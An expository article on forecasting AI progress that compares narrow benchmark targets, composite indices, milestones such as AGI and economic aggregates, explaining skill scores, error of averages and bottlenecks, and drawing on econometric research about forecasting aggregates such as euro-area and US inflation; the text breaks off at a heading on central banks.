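# Forecasting broad measures of AI progress and forecasting specific AI capabilities

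## What is being forecast, and how to compare forecasts

AI forecasting means making predictions about artificial intelligence that people can later check against events. Forecasts may cover what AI systems will be able to do, when they will reach a given level of ability, or how much AI will change the economy. Governments use them to plan regulation, and companies use them to plan investment. Methods range from extending trends in past test scores to asking large panels of experts for probabilities.

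Some forecasters think narrow targets, such as the score on a particular test, are predictable, while broad ones, such as general capability or the arrival of human-level AI, are not. Others think broad measures are easier to predict because the quirks of individual tests average out. Both views are hypotheses, and they are hard to compare because the targets are measured in different units and the forecasts cover different time horizons.

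### Four kinds of target

The narrowest kind of target is a component, meaning one specific, separately measured ability. The measurement usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which researchers score AI systems. One current benchmark, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 difficult questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead with 68%. A forecaster might predict the best score at the end of the following year. Even this score is an average of two parts, 78% on the reasoning questions and 58% on the knowledge questions, so whether a target counts as narrow or broad is a matter of degree.

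A composite index is one number computed from many benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to place AI systems on a single scale of general capability. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

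A milestone is an event that counts as reached when a stated condition holds. The best-known milestone in this field is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though surveys define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the institute's panel agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave 2050, assuming that AGI is reached this century.

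An economic aggregate is a total or average for a whole economy or industry, such as productivity, revenue or the growth of gross domestic product (GDP). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI company staff and other groups to predict annual US GDP growth. The median answer was 2.5%.

Some surveys collect forecasts of several of these targets from the same people. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites the public to predict benchmark scores and AI revenues for the year, and an earlier round also collected predicted dates for human-level AI.

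### The two claims

One argument that broad measures are harder to forecast is that their contents change. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its composite Intelligence Index, dropping one benchmark on which the best models scored close to the maximum and adding two others. In October it removed three more, added two, upgraded three and set new weights. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September. The same model scored 57 under the October version. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which was about what GPT-6 Astra had scored two months earlier. Anyone forecasting the index over that period needed to predict Artificial Analysis' changes to it as well as the progress of AI.

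Epoch AI's index has a milder version of the problem. Epoch refits its model whenever new results come in, so a system's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. The rules of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allow for this. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person who settles the market may adjust them to keep them comparable.

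Broad targets can also have bottlenecks, components that limit the whole however much the others improve. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AI that outperformed professionals in every non-physical occupation but one would still fall short of AGI. To predict when AI will reach the milestone, a forecaster has to work out which ability will arrive last and when. Many broad targets are also loosely defined. The AI Futures Project describes human-level machine intelligence as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, but no list of every cognitive task exists.

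The argument that broad measures are easier to forecast relies on averaging. A single benchmark score can change for reasons that have little to do with general progress, such as a developer tuning its latest model for that test or some of the questions being faulty. If a forecaster predicts scores on ten benchmarks, some too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel in the average. Averaging does not remove shared error, which affects many benchmarks at once, so the advantage of broad measures depends heavily on how large the shared error is.

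*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on the method behind Epoch AI's index, gives a second argument for broad measures. Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores at either extreme hardly distinguish weak models from strong ones. A combined scale links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, which gives forecasters a longer run of data to extrapolate.

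The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different targets. The averaging argument best fits a composite index, which works much like an average. It gives little reason to expect that forecasting when a milestone with a bottleneck will be reached is easy. GDP falls somewhere in between, because it adds up the output of many industries, but those industries supply one another. Specific measures can be loosely defined too. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the software that connected the model to the test. A question about the model's ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has two defensible answers unless it specifies that software.

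### A common yardstick

If one forecaster misses a benchmark score by five percentage points, another misses the arrival of human-level AI by five years, and a third misses annual GDP growth by half a percentage point, the errors alone don't show who did best, because the units differ. Even in a single unit, the size of an error means little by itself. A five-point error is bad on a benchmark that moves two points a year but good on one that moves forty.

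Weather forecasters have long dealt with this problem by comparing each forecast with a baseline, a simple rule that takes no expertise to apply, such as "tomorrow will be like today". Two useful baselines for AI are the no-change baseline, which repeats the latest value, and the trend baseline, which assumes that the recent change will happen again. If the best score on an invented benchmark was 20% in year 0 and 30% in year 1, the no-change baseline gives 30% for year 2 and the trend baseline gives 40%. The table continues the example for three years and includes an invented forecaster's predictions, each made one year in advance.

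| Year | Actual score | Forecaster | No change | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 42% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 54% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| 4 | 68% | 66% | 54% | 64% |
| Mean squared error | | 8 | 164 | 16 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses. The forecaster was off by 2, 4 and 2 points, so the squares are 4, 16 and 4, and their average is 8. Squaring keeps overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The skill score then compares the forecaster with a baseline:

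skill score = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. The units cancel in the division, so scores for benchmark forecasts and GDP forecasts are on the same scale.

The invented forecaster's skill is 1 − 8/164, or about 0.95, against the no-change baseline, but only 1 − 8/16, or 0.5, against the trend baseline. Beating the no-change baseline is easy when a quantity rises every year, so it shows little about the forecaster. The choice of baseline also depends on how the question is worded. A forecast of no change in the rate of GDP growth already implies that GDP will keep rising, so it is a trend baseline for GDP. The growth forecasts mentioned above make sense only when compared with a baseline. Standard forecasts for the US economy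 are around 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so the informative part of the 2.5% forecast is its difference from those figures.

Forecastability here means how much better a forecast can do than a simple baseline, for a given quantity and a given distance ahead. This differs from the everyday sense of "easy to predict". For example, if a composite index rises by almost exactly the same amount each year, anyone can predict it closely by extending the trend, so an expert could add almost nothing. An expert's forecast would have a high skill score against a baseline of no change, but a score close to zero against a baseline that extends the trend. A claim that broad measures are easier to forecast could use either sense, so it is worth asking which is meant.

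*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so this baseline cannot predict a sudden breakthrough or a plateau. A forecaster who foresees such a break will outperform the baseline most in the years when it happens. Results from a period without breaks are therefore a poor guide to how much expertise improves forecasts.

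Yes-or-no events need a different measure, because the forecast is a probability and the outcome is either 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). Forecasters are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some model will pass 90% on a benchmark this year, and it does. The squared difference is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The same forecaster gives a 30% chance that a company will double its revenue, and it does not, so the squared difference is 0.09. The Brier score is then 0.065. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, and with that as the baseline, the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.065/0.25, or 0.74.

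The Brier score works well for long lists of questions but badly for a single milestone. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by some date and it arrives, the penalty is 0.81, but one event isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster had poor judgment or bad luck. The no-change rule also scores misleadingly well, because someone who says "not this year" with complete confidence gets a perfect Brier score every year until the milestone arrives, and the worst possible score that year.

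### Lead time and resolution

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for. Most quantities are harder to predict at longer lead times, and a baseline that is reasonable at a short lead time can fail at a longer one. In the invented example, the trend baseline adds 14 points a year to a score of 68%. That is a reasonable guess for next year, but for the third year it gives an impossible score of 110%.

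The effect of lead time on a forecast's accuracy can easily be mistaken for the effect of breadth. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered one question about AI time horizons at the end of that year and another about AGI. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The panel was looking about eight months ahead on the first question and several decades ahead on the second. If the time horizon forecasts turn out to be more accurate, the reason could be that the target is narrower or just that it is closer.

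A fair test would hold lead time fixed, which is hard to do. Benchmarks often do not last long enough for a ten-year forecast. For example, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index because the best models had saturated it. But the milestones that interest people most may be decades away. Existing forecasts of milestones therefore tend to have longer lead times than existing forecasts of components.

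A forecast also has to resolve, meaning that somebody can establish the right answer by an agreed rule. GDP growth resolves because statistical agencies publish it, although they revise the figures later. The part of GDP growth caused by AI does not resolve in the same way, because no agency can observe the economy as it would have been without AI. The AGI question above resolves by a vote of the panel. This is a sensible way to handle a vague concept, but respondents are then predicting experts' future opinions, which may run ahead of or behind the technology.

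### Three ways for a forecast to fail

A forecast can fail because the quantity is noisy. Even when the target is clear and past data exist, the outcome may depend partly on chance, such as which company happens to release a model in the last week of December. Averaging reduces this noise, and forecasters can also account for it by giving a range instead of a single number.

If a forecast is poorly defined, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree on whether it came true, and more data will not settle the disagreement. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what a dated forecast needs: an explicit target, something to measure progress against (such as time or the computing power used in training), and a rule for when the threshold has been crossed. If a new version of a benchmark replaces the old one partway through, the forecaster also needs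 a defensible way to convert scores between versions. Otherwise, a jump in scores may reflect a change in the test.

A related difficulty arises when a precise score is used as a proxy for something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts unreliable measurement among the main challenges in forecasting AI capabilities. It gives the example of a model that has 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark but may not be able to build working software. Someone who correctly predicted the 90% could still be wrong about the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure.

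Finally, Costa notes that a criterion can be well defined while the public evidence on it is too thin to support a forecast. For instance, to predict capability from training compute, a forecaster needs a good number of systems for which both figures are public, and many developers don't publish their compute figures. Milestones are the extreme case. Human-level AI has not arrived before, so there are no earlier arrivals from which to estimate a typical delay or to check whether past forecasters were too early or too late. A forecaster can still construct a trend baseline, but only by extrapolating some other quantity and assuming the level at which the milestone will have been reached. Past data on that quantity can be used to test the extrapolation, but not the assumed level.

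## What adding components together does to forecast error

How much averaging reduces forecast error depends on how many components go into the average and how closely their errors move together.

### The error of an average

If a composite index is the plain average of N benchmark scores, a forecaster can predict it by predicting every score and averaging the predictions. In this example, the benchmark forecasts are right on average, each has a typical error of s points (the square root of its mean squared error), and the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of r. When r is 0, the error on one benchmark doesn't help predict the error on another, and when r is 1, the forecaster misses every score by the same amount in the same direction.

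The error on the index is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N squared errors, which average s², and N(N − 1) products of two different errors, which average rs². Dividing the total by N² gives the mean squared error of the index, s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N. After rearranging and taking the square root, the result is:

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

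The r under the square root represents the error that the benchmarks share. It does not depend on N, so adding benchmarks never reduces it. The other term comes from errors specific to individual benchmarks, and it shrinks as N grows.

If the index averages 20 benchmarks and the typical error on each is 10 points, the typical error of the index is 2.2 points when the errors are independent and 7.2 points when their correlation is 0.5. The table gives the typical error of the index for other cases.

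| Correlation | 5 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the benchmarks' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 benchmarks instead of 20 reduces the error by only slightly more than a tenth of a point. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook, limits the benefit of averaging to what ten independent benchmarks would give.

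The formula also assumes equal weights. If one benchmark carries half the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, the typical error with independent errors is 5.1 points instead of 2.2. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, describe the same limit for estimates made from industry totals. The precision of these estimates improves without limit only if no single firm makes up a large part of the total. Firm sizes are very uneven, so Welsch and Kuh expected the improvement to stop early. Pesaran and Chudik (2014), in *Aggregation in large dynamic panels*, give a general version for economies with many interacting units. Shocks to individual units are sure to vanish from a large aggregate only if no weight dominates and the shocks are weakly correlated.

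If an index's weights are fixed, known, never negative and add up to one, the size of the forecast error on the index, in points, cannot exceed the weighted average size of the errors on its components, however those errors are correlated. Suppose a forecaster is 8 points too high on one benchmark and 2 points too low on another. The two errors average 5 points in size, but the forecast of the benchmarks' average is only 3 points too high. If both forecasts are too high, by 8 and 2 points, the forecast of the average is 5 points too high, the same as the average error.

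Some components may be much easier to predict than the index, even when the index is easier to predict than the average component. If one benchmark has a typical forecast error of 2 points and another has 20, and the errors are independent, the average of the two benchmarks has a typical error of about 10 points.

### Error compared with a quantity's own variation

Forecastability is measured against a baseline, and averaging components makes the baseline more accurate too. When components go up and down for separate reasons, their movements partly cancel, so a simple rule predicts the average better than it predicts any component. An expert's error can therefore shrink or stay the same even as the expert stops beating the baseline.

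In both of the following invented cases, an index averages 100 benchmarks, and the baseline forecast is that each score will rise by its usual yearly amount. Each score's actual rise differs from the usual one for two unrelated reasons, so the variances they cause (the average squared departures from the usual rise) add together.

In case A, each benchmark has its own movement with a variance of 9, which a well-informed forecaster can predict, perhaps because developers announce which skills they are working on. The benchmarks also share one shock with a variance of 1 that nobody can predict. For a single benchmark, the baseline's mean squared error is 10 and the forecaster's is 1, so 90% of the variation is predictable and the forecaster's skill score is 0.9. In the index, the separate movements mostly cancel and their variance falls to 9 ÷ 100, or 0.09, while the shock's variance stays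 at 1. The predictable part is now 0.09 out of 1.09, or about 8%.

The forecaster's typical error is 1 point for both a single benchmark and the index, so the rule about fixed-weight averages still holds. The index is less forecastable only because the movements the forecaster could foresee have cancelled out.

In Case B, the shared movement, with a variance of 1, is instead a predictable trend, and the separate movements, with a variance of 9, are noise. Only 10% of the variation in a single benchmark is predictable, but averaging removes most of the noise, so about 92% of the variation in the index is predictable. The typical error falls from 3 points for a single benchmark to 0.3 for the index.

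| Benchmarks in the index | Predictable share, case A | Predictable share, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% |
| 100 | 8% | 92% |

Real benchmarks mix the two cases, because both their shared and their separate movements are partly predictable. As an index adds benchmarks, their separate movements average out, and the index becomes about as predictable as the shared movement alone. A single benchmark's predictability lies between that of its shared movement and that of its separate movement. A broad index is therefore easier to forecast than a typical component if shared movements are easier to predict than separate ones, and harder to forecast if they are harder to predict.

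For AI, some shared influences are fairly predictable. Data centres take years to plan and build, so forecasters can see part of the future supply of computing power. Others come as shocks, such as a new training method that works across many subjects or a sudden restriction on chip exports. Separate movements are also only partly predictable. A benchmark near its maximum has little room to rise, but few outsiders know which test a developer will tune its next model for. Over a year or two, AI probably looks more like case B, because most of what sets one benchmark apart from the others in a given year is hard to predict. That is a judgement about likely causes, and a run of surprising breakthroughs would weaken it.

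Researchers have found, across many models, that a model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others, so the shared part of the scores is large. These correlations don't show whether anyone could have predicted that part.

### How lead time changes the balance

Shared and separate errors can also grow at different speeds. Suppose a shared, permanent shock with a typical size of 3 points affects every benchmark each year, and each published score also contains an error of about 10 points that is specific to that test and does not build up over time. One year ahead, the typical error is 10.4 points for a single score and 3.7 for the average of 20. Ten years ahead, the yearly shocks have built up to about 9.5 points, and the typical errors are 13.8 and 9.7. Averaging therefore removes almost two-thirds of the error one year ahead but less than a third ten years ahead. An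 index that is easy to predict one year ahead may be almost as hard to predict as its components ten years ahead.

Adding components together also has an effect in the other direction. The econometrician Clive Granger showed that shocks can fade much more slowly from an aggregate than from its parts, and Pesaran and Chudik built on his result. If one component keeps 50% of a shock from each year to the next and another keeps 95%, their average keeps 72.5% after one year. At that rate only 4% would remain after ten years, but the actual figure is about 30%, nearly all of it in the slow component. Past values of the aggregate therefore help with forecasts further ahead than its first few years would suggest. Studying consumer prices in Germany, France and Italy, Pesaran and Chudik found that such differences between components could not explain the persistence of inflation by themselves, and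 that persistent shared influences were also needed.

### What economists found

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether to study totals or the units that make them up. In 1954 Henri Theil analysed the bias that can arise when a researcher fits one equation to totals although the underlying units respond differently to the same cause. Data on the individual units also contain more information, which suggested that researchers who used them should do at least as well as those who used totals.

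Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches challenged this view in their 1960 article *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, reports that they found two instances in which the equation for the total explained more than the equations for the units, contradicting one of Theil's theorems. The economist Robert Solow thought more evidence was needed, but he cited the article approvingly and called the belief in disaggregation "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession".

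Part of the explanation is an effect that Grunfeld and Griliches called synchronisation. Welsch and Kuh show that the variation in a total contains the same term, 1 + (N − 1)r, as the error formula above, but here r is the correlation between the causes acting on the units rather than between forecast errors. When the causes move together, their effects stand out in the total, and the separate noise cancels. Correlation between causes that a forecaster can observe therefore makes the total easier to forecast, while correlation between forecast errors makes it harder.

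*Implications of Aggregation with Common Factors* (Granger, 1987) extends the argument to economic totals, many of which sum over a huge number of units. The United States at that time had more than 80 million households and two and a half million corporations. With numbers that large, influences common to all the units largely determine the total, even if they hardly matter to any one household or firm. Someone who studies individual households may therefore miss the influence that drives the economy, as in case B. AI indices have far fewer parts, and with ten benchmarks the predictable share in case B is only 53%.

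Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, studied why some American manufacturers spent more on research, relative to their output, than others did. A firm's past growth accounted for only 2% to 4% of the differences between firms within each of four industries, but past growth accounted for 99% of the differences between the four industries' averages. The estimated effect of growth was also at least 19 times as strong between industries as within them.

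Pakes attributes this to influences that all firms in an industry share, such as the prospects of its market. If these influences are correlated with the industry's growth, a comparison of industries can detect them, but a comparison of firms within one industry cannot. The 99% comes from four data points, so it exaggerates how reliable the relationship is, and it measures fit to past data rather than forecast accuracy. Even a reliable relationship between industries would not help predict one firm from its own growth. Similarly, an AI index could closely follow total computing power even if computing power were a poor predictor of the next score on a particular test.

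*Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Lütkepohl, 2010) distinguishes between forecasting a total directly from its own history and forecasting its components and then adding them up. Component data cannot hurt a forecaster who knows the correct model, because they can ignore whatever is irrelevant. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate that model from limited data, and every extra component adds more quantities to estimate.

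In *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, Lütkepohl (2010) tested this trade-off on monthly unemployment rates for the euro area, using a baseline model based only on the history of the area-wide rate. For forecasts 12 months ahead, adding Germany's rate to the model cut the typical error to 67% of the baseline's. Adding the rates of France, Spain and Italy as well raised it to 114%. Under a rule that let the models use more past months, the figures were 65% and 96%, so the four-country model slightly beat the baseline but lost most of the gain from adding Germany alone.

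His simulations followed the same pattern. When five artificial components behaved alike, including them in the model only increased the error. When they behaved very differently, some component data helped, especially at short lead times. In their work on US inflation, David Hendry and Kirstin Hubrich also advised using only a few components. The first forecasts in the unemployment test drew on ten years of monthly data. Many AI benchmarks have much shorter histories, so a model with dozens of interacting benchmarks would probably forecast poorly.

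The wider record is also mixed. Cobb (2018), in *Improving Underlying Scenarios for Aggregate Forecasts*, notes that neither direct nor component forecasts are always better, and proposes combining them according to how reliable each is. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, tested the hypothesis that a single equation for total employment in Britain loses nothing compared with separate equations for forty industries, and firmly rejected it. A smooth total may still leave out information that its components contain.

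### When the weights or the members change

The guarantee for an average holds only while its weights stay fixed, and the weights of many real aggregates change. The European Union's unemployment rate, for instance, is an average of national rates weighted by the size of each country's workforce, and both the workforces and the list of member countries change. Lütkepohl therefore treats the weights as random and unknown to the forecaster in advance.

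The error then has two sources. One is the usual error on the components, and the other is the error on the weights, multiplied by the predicted component values. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts scores of 80% and 20% on two benchmarks and expects equal weights, so the forecast for the index is 50. If the publisher instead gives the benchmarks weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the index is 38, and the forecast is 12 points too high even though both component predictions were correct.

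Changing the weights adds more error the more the components' scores differ. If both scores had been 50%, changing the weights would not have moved the index. The error is largest when a publisher replaces an easy benchmark, on which models score close to the maximum, with a hard one, as Artificial Analysis did when it revised its Intelligence Index in 2026.

A forecaster can also predict the weights. Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, did so for the combined economic growth of the United States, Canada and Mexico. They forecast each country's growth and weight separately, then combined the forecasts. For 1995 to 2007, the typical error a year ahead was about 8% lower than when forecasting the total from its own history. A method that used the countries' growth rates without predicting the weights reduced the error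 by about 4%. When the test period ran to the end of 2010, and so included the financial crisis, the full method's gain fell to about 2%. Detail about separate countries helps little when a crisis hits three closely linked economies together.

Those weights changed gradually, so past weights were a good guide to future ones. An AI index changes when its publisher decides to revise it. Publishers often drop a benchmark once the best models approach its maximum score, so forecasters have some warning of which benchmarks will be dropped, but much less of what will replace them.

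### Bottlenecks

Some totals are not averages at all. Consider a job with several steps that have to happen one after another, such as designing a drug, making it and testing it on patients. Let AI speed up a share of the work by a factor k and leave the rest as it was. If the whole job used to take one year, the faster part now takes share ÷ k of a year and the rest takes 1 − share. The overall speed-up is therefore:

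speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − share) + share ÷ k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table gives the results for three shares.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI speeds up 90% of the work, the whole job can become at most ten times faster, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. If AI is 100 times faster on the work it speeds up, raising its share from 90% to 95% increases the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 16.8, which is more than any increase in AI's speed alone could achieve. Once AI is much faster than people at most of a job, a forecaster therefore gains much more from a better estimate of the remaining share than from a better estimate of AI's speed.

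This can make a broad measure easier or harder to predict. If a forecaster is confident that half of the job will stay untouched, the overall speed-up will be between 1.8 and 2 for any k above ten, so even large uncertainty about k hardly matters. But if the untouched share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the speed-up with k at 100 could be anywhere from 9 to 50, and the forecast of the total could be off by a factor of five even if every benchmark forecast were accurate.

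The formula assumes a fixed list of steps that nobody can skip or swap. But people may find a way around a slow step, or do more of the kinds of work that have become cheap. Growth models that allow for bottlenecks usually relax this assumption by letting parts of the economy substitute for each other to some extent.

### Milestones that need every task

Many definitions of human-level AI require success at every task on a list. Averaging does not help here, because a very good result on one task cannot make up for failure on another. Suppose forecasters agree that AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of 20 tasks by a certain date. The chance that it masters all of them is about 12% (0.9^20) if the outcomes are independent, and 90% if AI masters either all of the tasks or none. Forecasters who agree on every task can therefore disagree widely about the milestone if they make different assumptions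 about how the outcomes are related.

If some tasks compete for the same researchers, success on one could make failure on another more likely. The chance of mastering them all could then be lower than if the tasks were independent, and could be as low as zero.

In a more realistic example, one shared cause affects every task. Suppose there is an 80% chance that general progress is fast, in which case AI has a 99% chance of mastering each task, and a 20% chance that it is slow, in which case AI has a 54% chance. Each task still has a 90% chance overall. The chance that AI masters all 20 is about 65%, almost all of it from the fast scenario. The forecast for all 20 tasks depends mostly on the general pace of progress, and forecasts of single tasks provide little information about that pace.

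Small changes in the definition matter just as much. Requiring 18 of the 20 tasks instead of all of them raises the chance of reaching the milestone from 12% to 68%, assuming the tasks are independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI similarly allows AI to fall short on some tasks within an occupation, but not on whole occupations.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose the best guess for each of the 20 tasks is 2035, with a typical error of five years, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, AI would complete the last task about nine years later, in 2044. A forecaster who gives 2035 for the whole milestone will be too early on average, even though none of the individual forecasts is biased. The gap would be much smaller if the errors were strongly correlated. The bias reverses for a milestone that requires only one success, such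 as the first AI system to pass any of 20 tests, which tends to come earlier than the typical date for a single test.

### When the total affects its parts

The calculations above assume that the components determine the total, but sometimes the total also affects the components. In Pakes's example, firms benefit from their region's total output because a busy region attracts equipment suppliers and training centres. Suppose a 1% rise in regional output raises each firm's output by f%. An improvement that directly adds 1% to every firm's output then adds a further f% through the region, then f²%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − f)%.

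The multiplier is 2 when f is 0.5, 5 when f is 0.8 and 10 when f is 0.9, so when feedback is strong, a small error in f causes a large error in the total. A researcher who compares firms within one region cannot detect the feedback, because regional output is the same for all of them.

AI development may contain a similar loop, in which better systems help their developers build the next ones. A forecaster who extrapolates 20 benchmarks separately from data collected when the loop was weak would underestimate progress on all of them if the loop became strong. Almost all of the error would be shared, so averaging the 20 forecasts would remove very little of it.

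Feedback can also have a steadying effect. Pakes notes that an industry can draw workers and materials from other industries by offering higher prices, but a whole economy has no such reserve. Similarly, one AI developer can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but all developers together can buy only as many as manufacturers produce. When chips are scarce, the industry's total computing power may be easier to predict than any one company's.

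## The record of economic forecasting

Economists can test how adding components together affects forecasts, because statistical agencies publish many economic totals alongside their parts. Much of the research concerns consumer price inflation, the rate at which the prices households pay are rising. Agencies collect thousands of prices every month, group them into components such as food, energy and services, and weight each component by its share of household spending. Researchers can fit a model to the data up to some past month, forecast the following months, and compare several methods at the same lead time, though they can rarely make such a clean comparison with AI forecasts.

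### Three ways to forecast inflation

In an invented price index, food has a weight of 20%, energy 10% and everything else 70%. Over the past year food prices rose by 4%, energy prices by 10% and other prices by 2%, so overall inflation was 3.2%. A forecaster wants to predict next year's inflation.

Direct forecasting uses only the history of the total. If inflation has typically been 1 percentage point plus half of the previous year's rate, and this year's rate is 3.2%, the forecast for next year is 1 + 0.5 × 3.2, or 2.6%.

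Bottom-up forecasting predicts each component separately, then takes the weighted sum. A big rise in energy prices often doesn't last, so the energy equation might predict only 1%. If the food equation predicts 3% and the equation for other prices predicts 2%, the total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 2, or 2.1%.

Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, proposed a mixed method that forecasts the total with a single equation but adds information on its parts. For example, the inflation forecast might be 1 point plus 0.6 times overall inflation, minus 0.05 times energy inflation. If overall inflation is 3.2% and energy inflation is 10%, the forecast is 1 + 1.92 − 0.5, or about 2.4%. The energy term is negative because inflation tends to fall back after a rise caused by energy prices.

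Hendry and Hubrich show that if a forecaster knew exactly how prices behave, a single equation containing all the information on the components would do as well as adding up separate forecasts. In practice, each added component means more numbers to estimate. The direct equation above has two, the mixed one has three, and the bottom-up method has six, two for each of the three components. The bottom-up total grows quickly with the number of components if each can also depend on the past values of all the others.

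### Inflation in the euro area and the United States

Hubrich (2003), in *Forecasting euro area inflation*, tested whether the bottom-up method improves inflation forecasts for the countries that share the euro. She split the price index into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services, and used monthly data from 1992 to 2001. Adding up component forecasts did not necessarily help predict annual inflation twelve months ahead. The result changed when she left out unprocessed food and energy, the components most exposed to outside shocks such as oil prices. Demers and De Champlain (2005), in *Forecasting Core Inflation in Canada*, report that bottom-up forecasts of this narrower kind of index beat direct ones.

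Hendry and Hubrich compared all three methods on the same five components. They fitted their models to data from January 1992 to January 1998, made forecasts, added a month of data and repeated the exercise until the end of 2000. The table gives the typical errors for annual inflation, in percentage points.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.137 | 0.431 | 0.740 |
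| Bottom-up | 0.139 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| Mixed, all five components | 0.143 | 0.451 | 0.800 |
| Mixed, components picked by software | 0.134 | 0.465 | 0.832 |

One month ahead, the methods were almost equally accurate. Twelve months ahead, the bottom-up error was 19% larger than the direct error. A more complex bottom-up model, in which each component depended on the past two months of all five components, had an error of 1.402 points, nearly double the direct error. That model had more than 50 numbers to estimate, and only six years of data were available at the start of the test.

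These rankings are fragile. When Hendry and Hubrich used a different statistical rule to choose how many past months to include, the error of the direct forecast twelve months ahead rose from 0.740 to 0.921, slightly above the 0.904 for the bottom-up forecast under the same rule. Changing the rule affected the error more than switching between the two methods. Hendry and Hubrich also ran no significance tests because the test period was too short for reliable results.

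They attribute the poor bottom-up results partly to unexpected shocks that pushed several components in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel. The relationships between components were also changing. The correlation between monthly changes in service prices and in overall prices was 0.71 in data up to January 1998, but 0.49 in data up to December 2001. An equation that relies on such relationships becomes less reliable when they weaken. The direct method is more robust because it does not use them.

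For the United States, Hendry and Hubrich split prices into food, industrial goods, energy and services, and tested forecasts for 1998 to 2004. When the models used data from 1990 onwards, adding component data to the overall index improved forecasts slightly at one month ahead but not at twelve. When the data went back to 1980, every model that added component data beat the model using the overall index alone at twelve months, the best by 23%. Prices swung much more in the 1980s, so the longer sample had more variation from which to estimate the models.

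However, the longer history made the direct model worse. Its error twelve months ahead was 0.98 points with data from 1980 and 0.78 with data from 1990. The best mixed model's error was about 0.75, only around 4% lower than the best direct model's. Most of the apparent 23% gain came from comparing the mixed model with the weaker direct model.

The published version of this work, Hendry and Hubrich's *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (2011), tested ways of using components to forecast US inflation before and after 1984, around when inflation became lower and steadier. The results supported their theory that the methods differ in accuracy mainly because forecasters choose imperfect equations and estimate them from limited data. Forecasters can reduce both problems by selecting a few useful components or condensing many into a few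 common factors.

### Evidence from central banks

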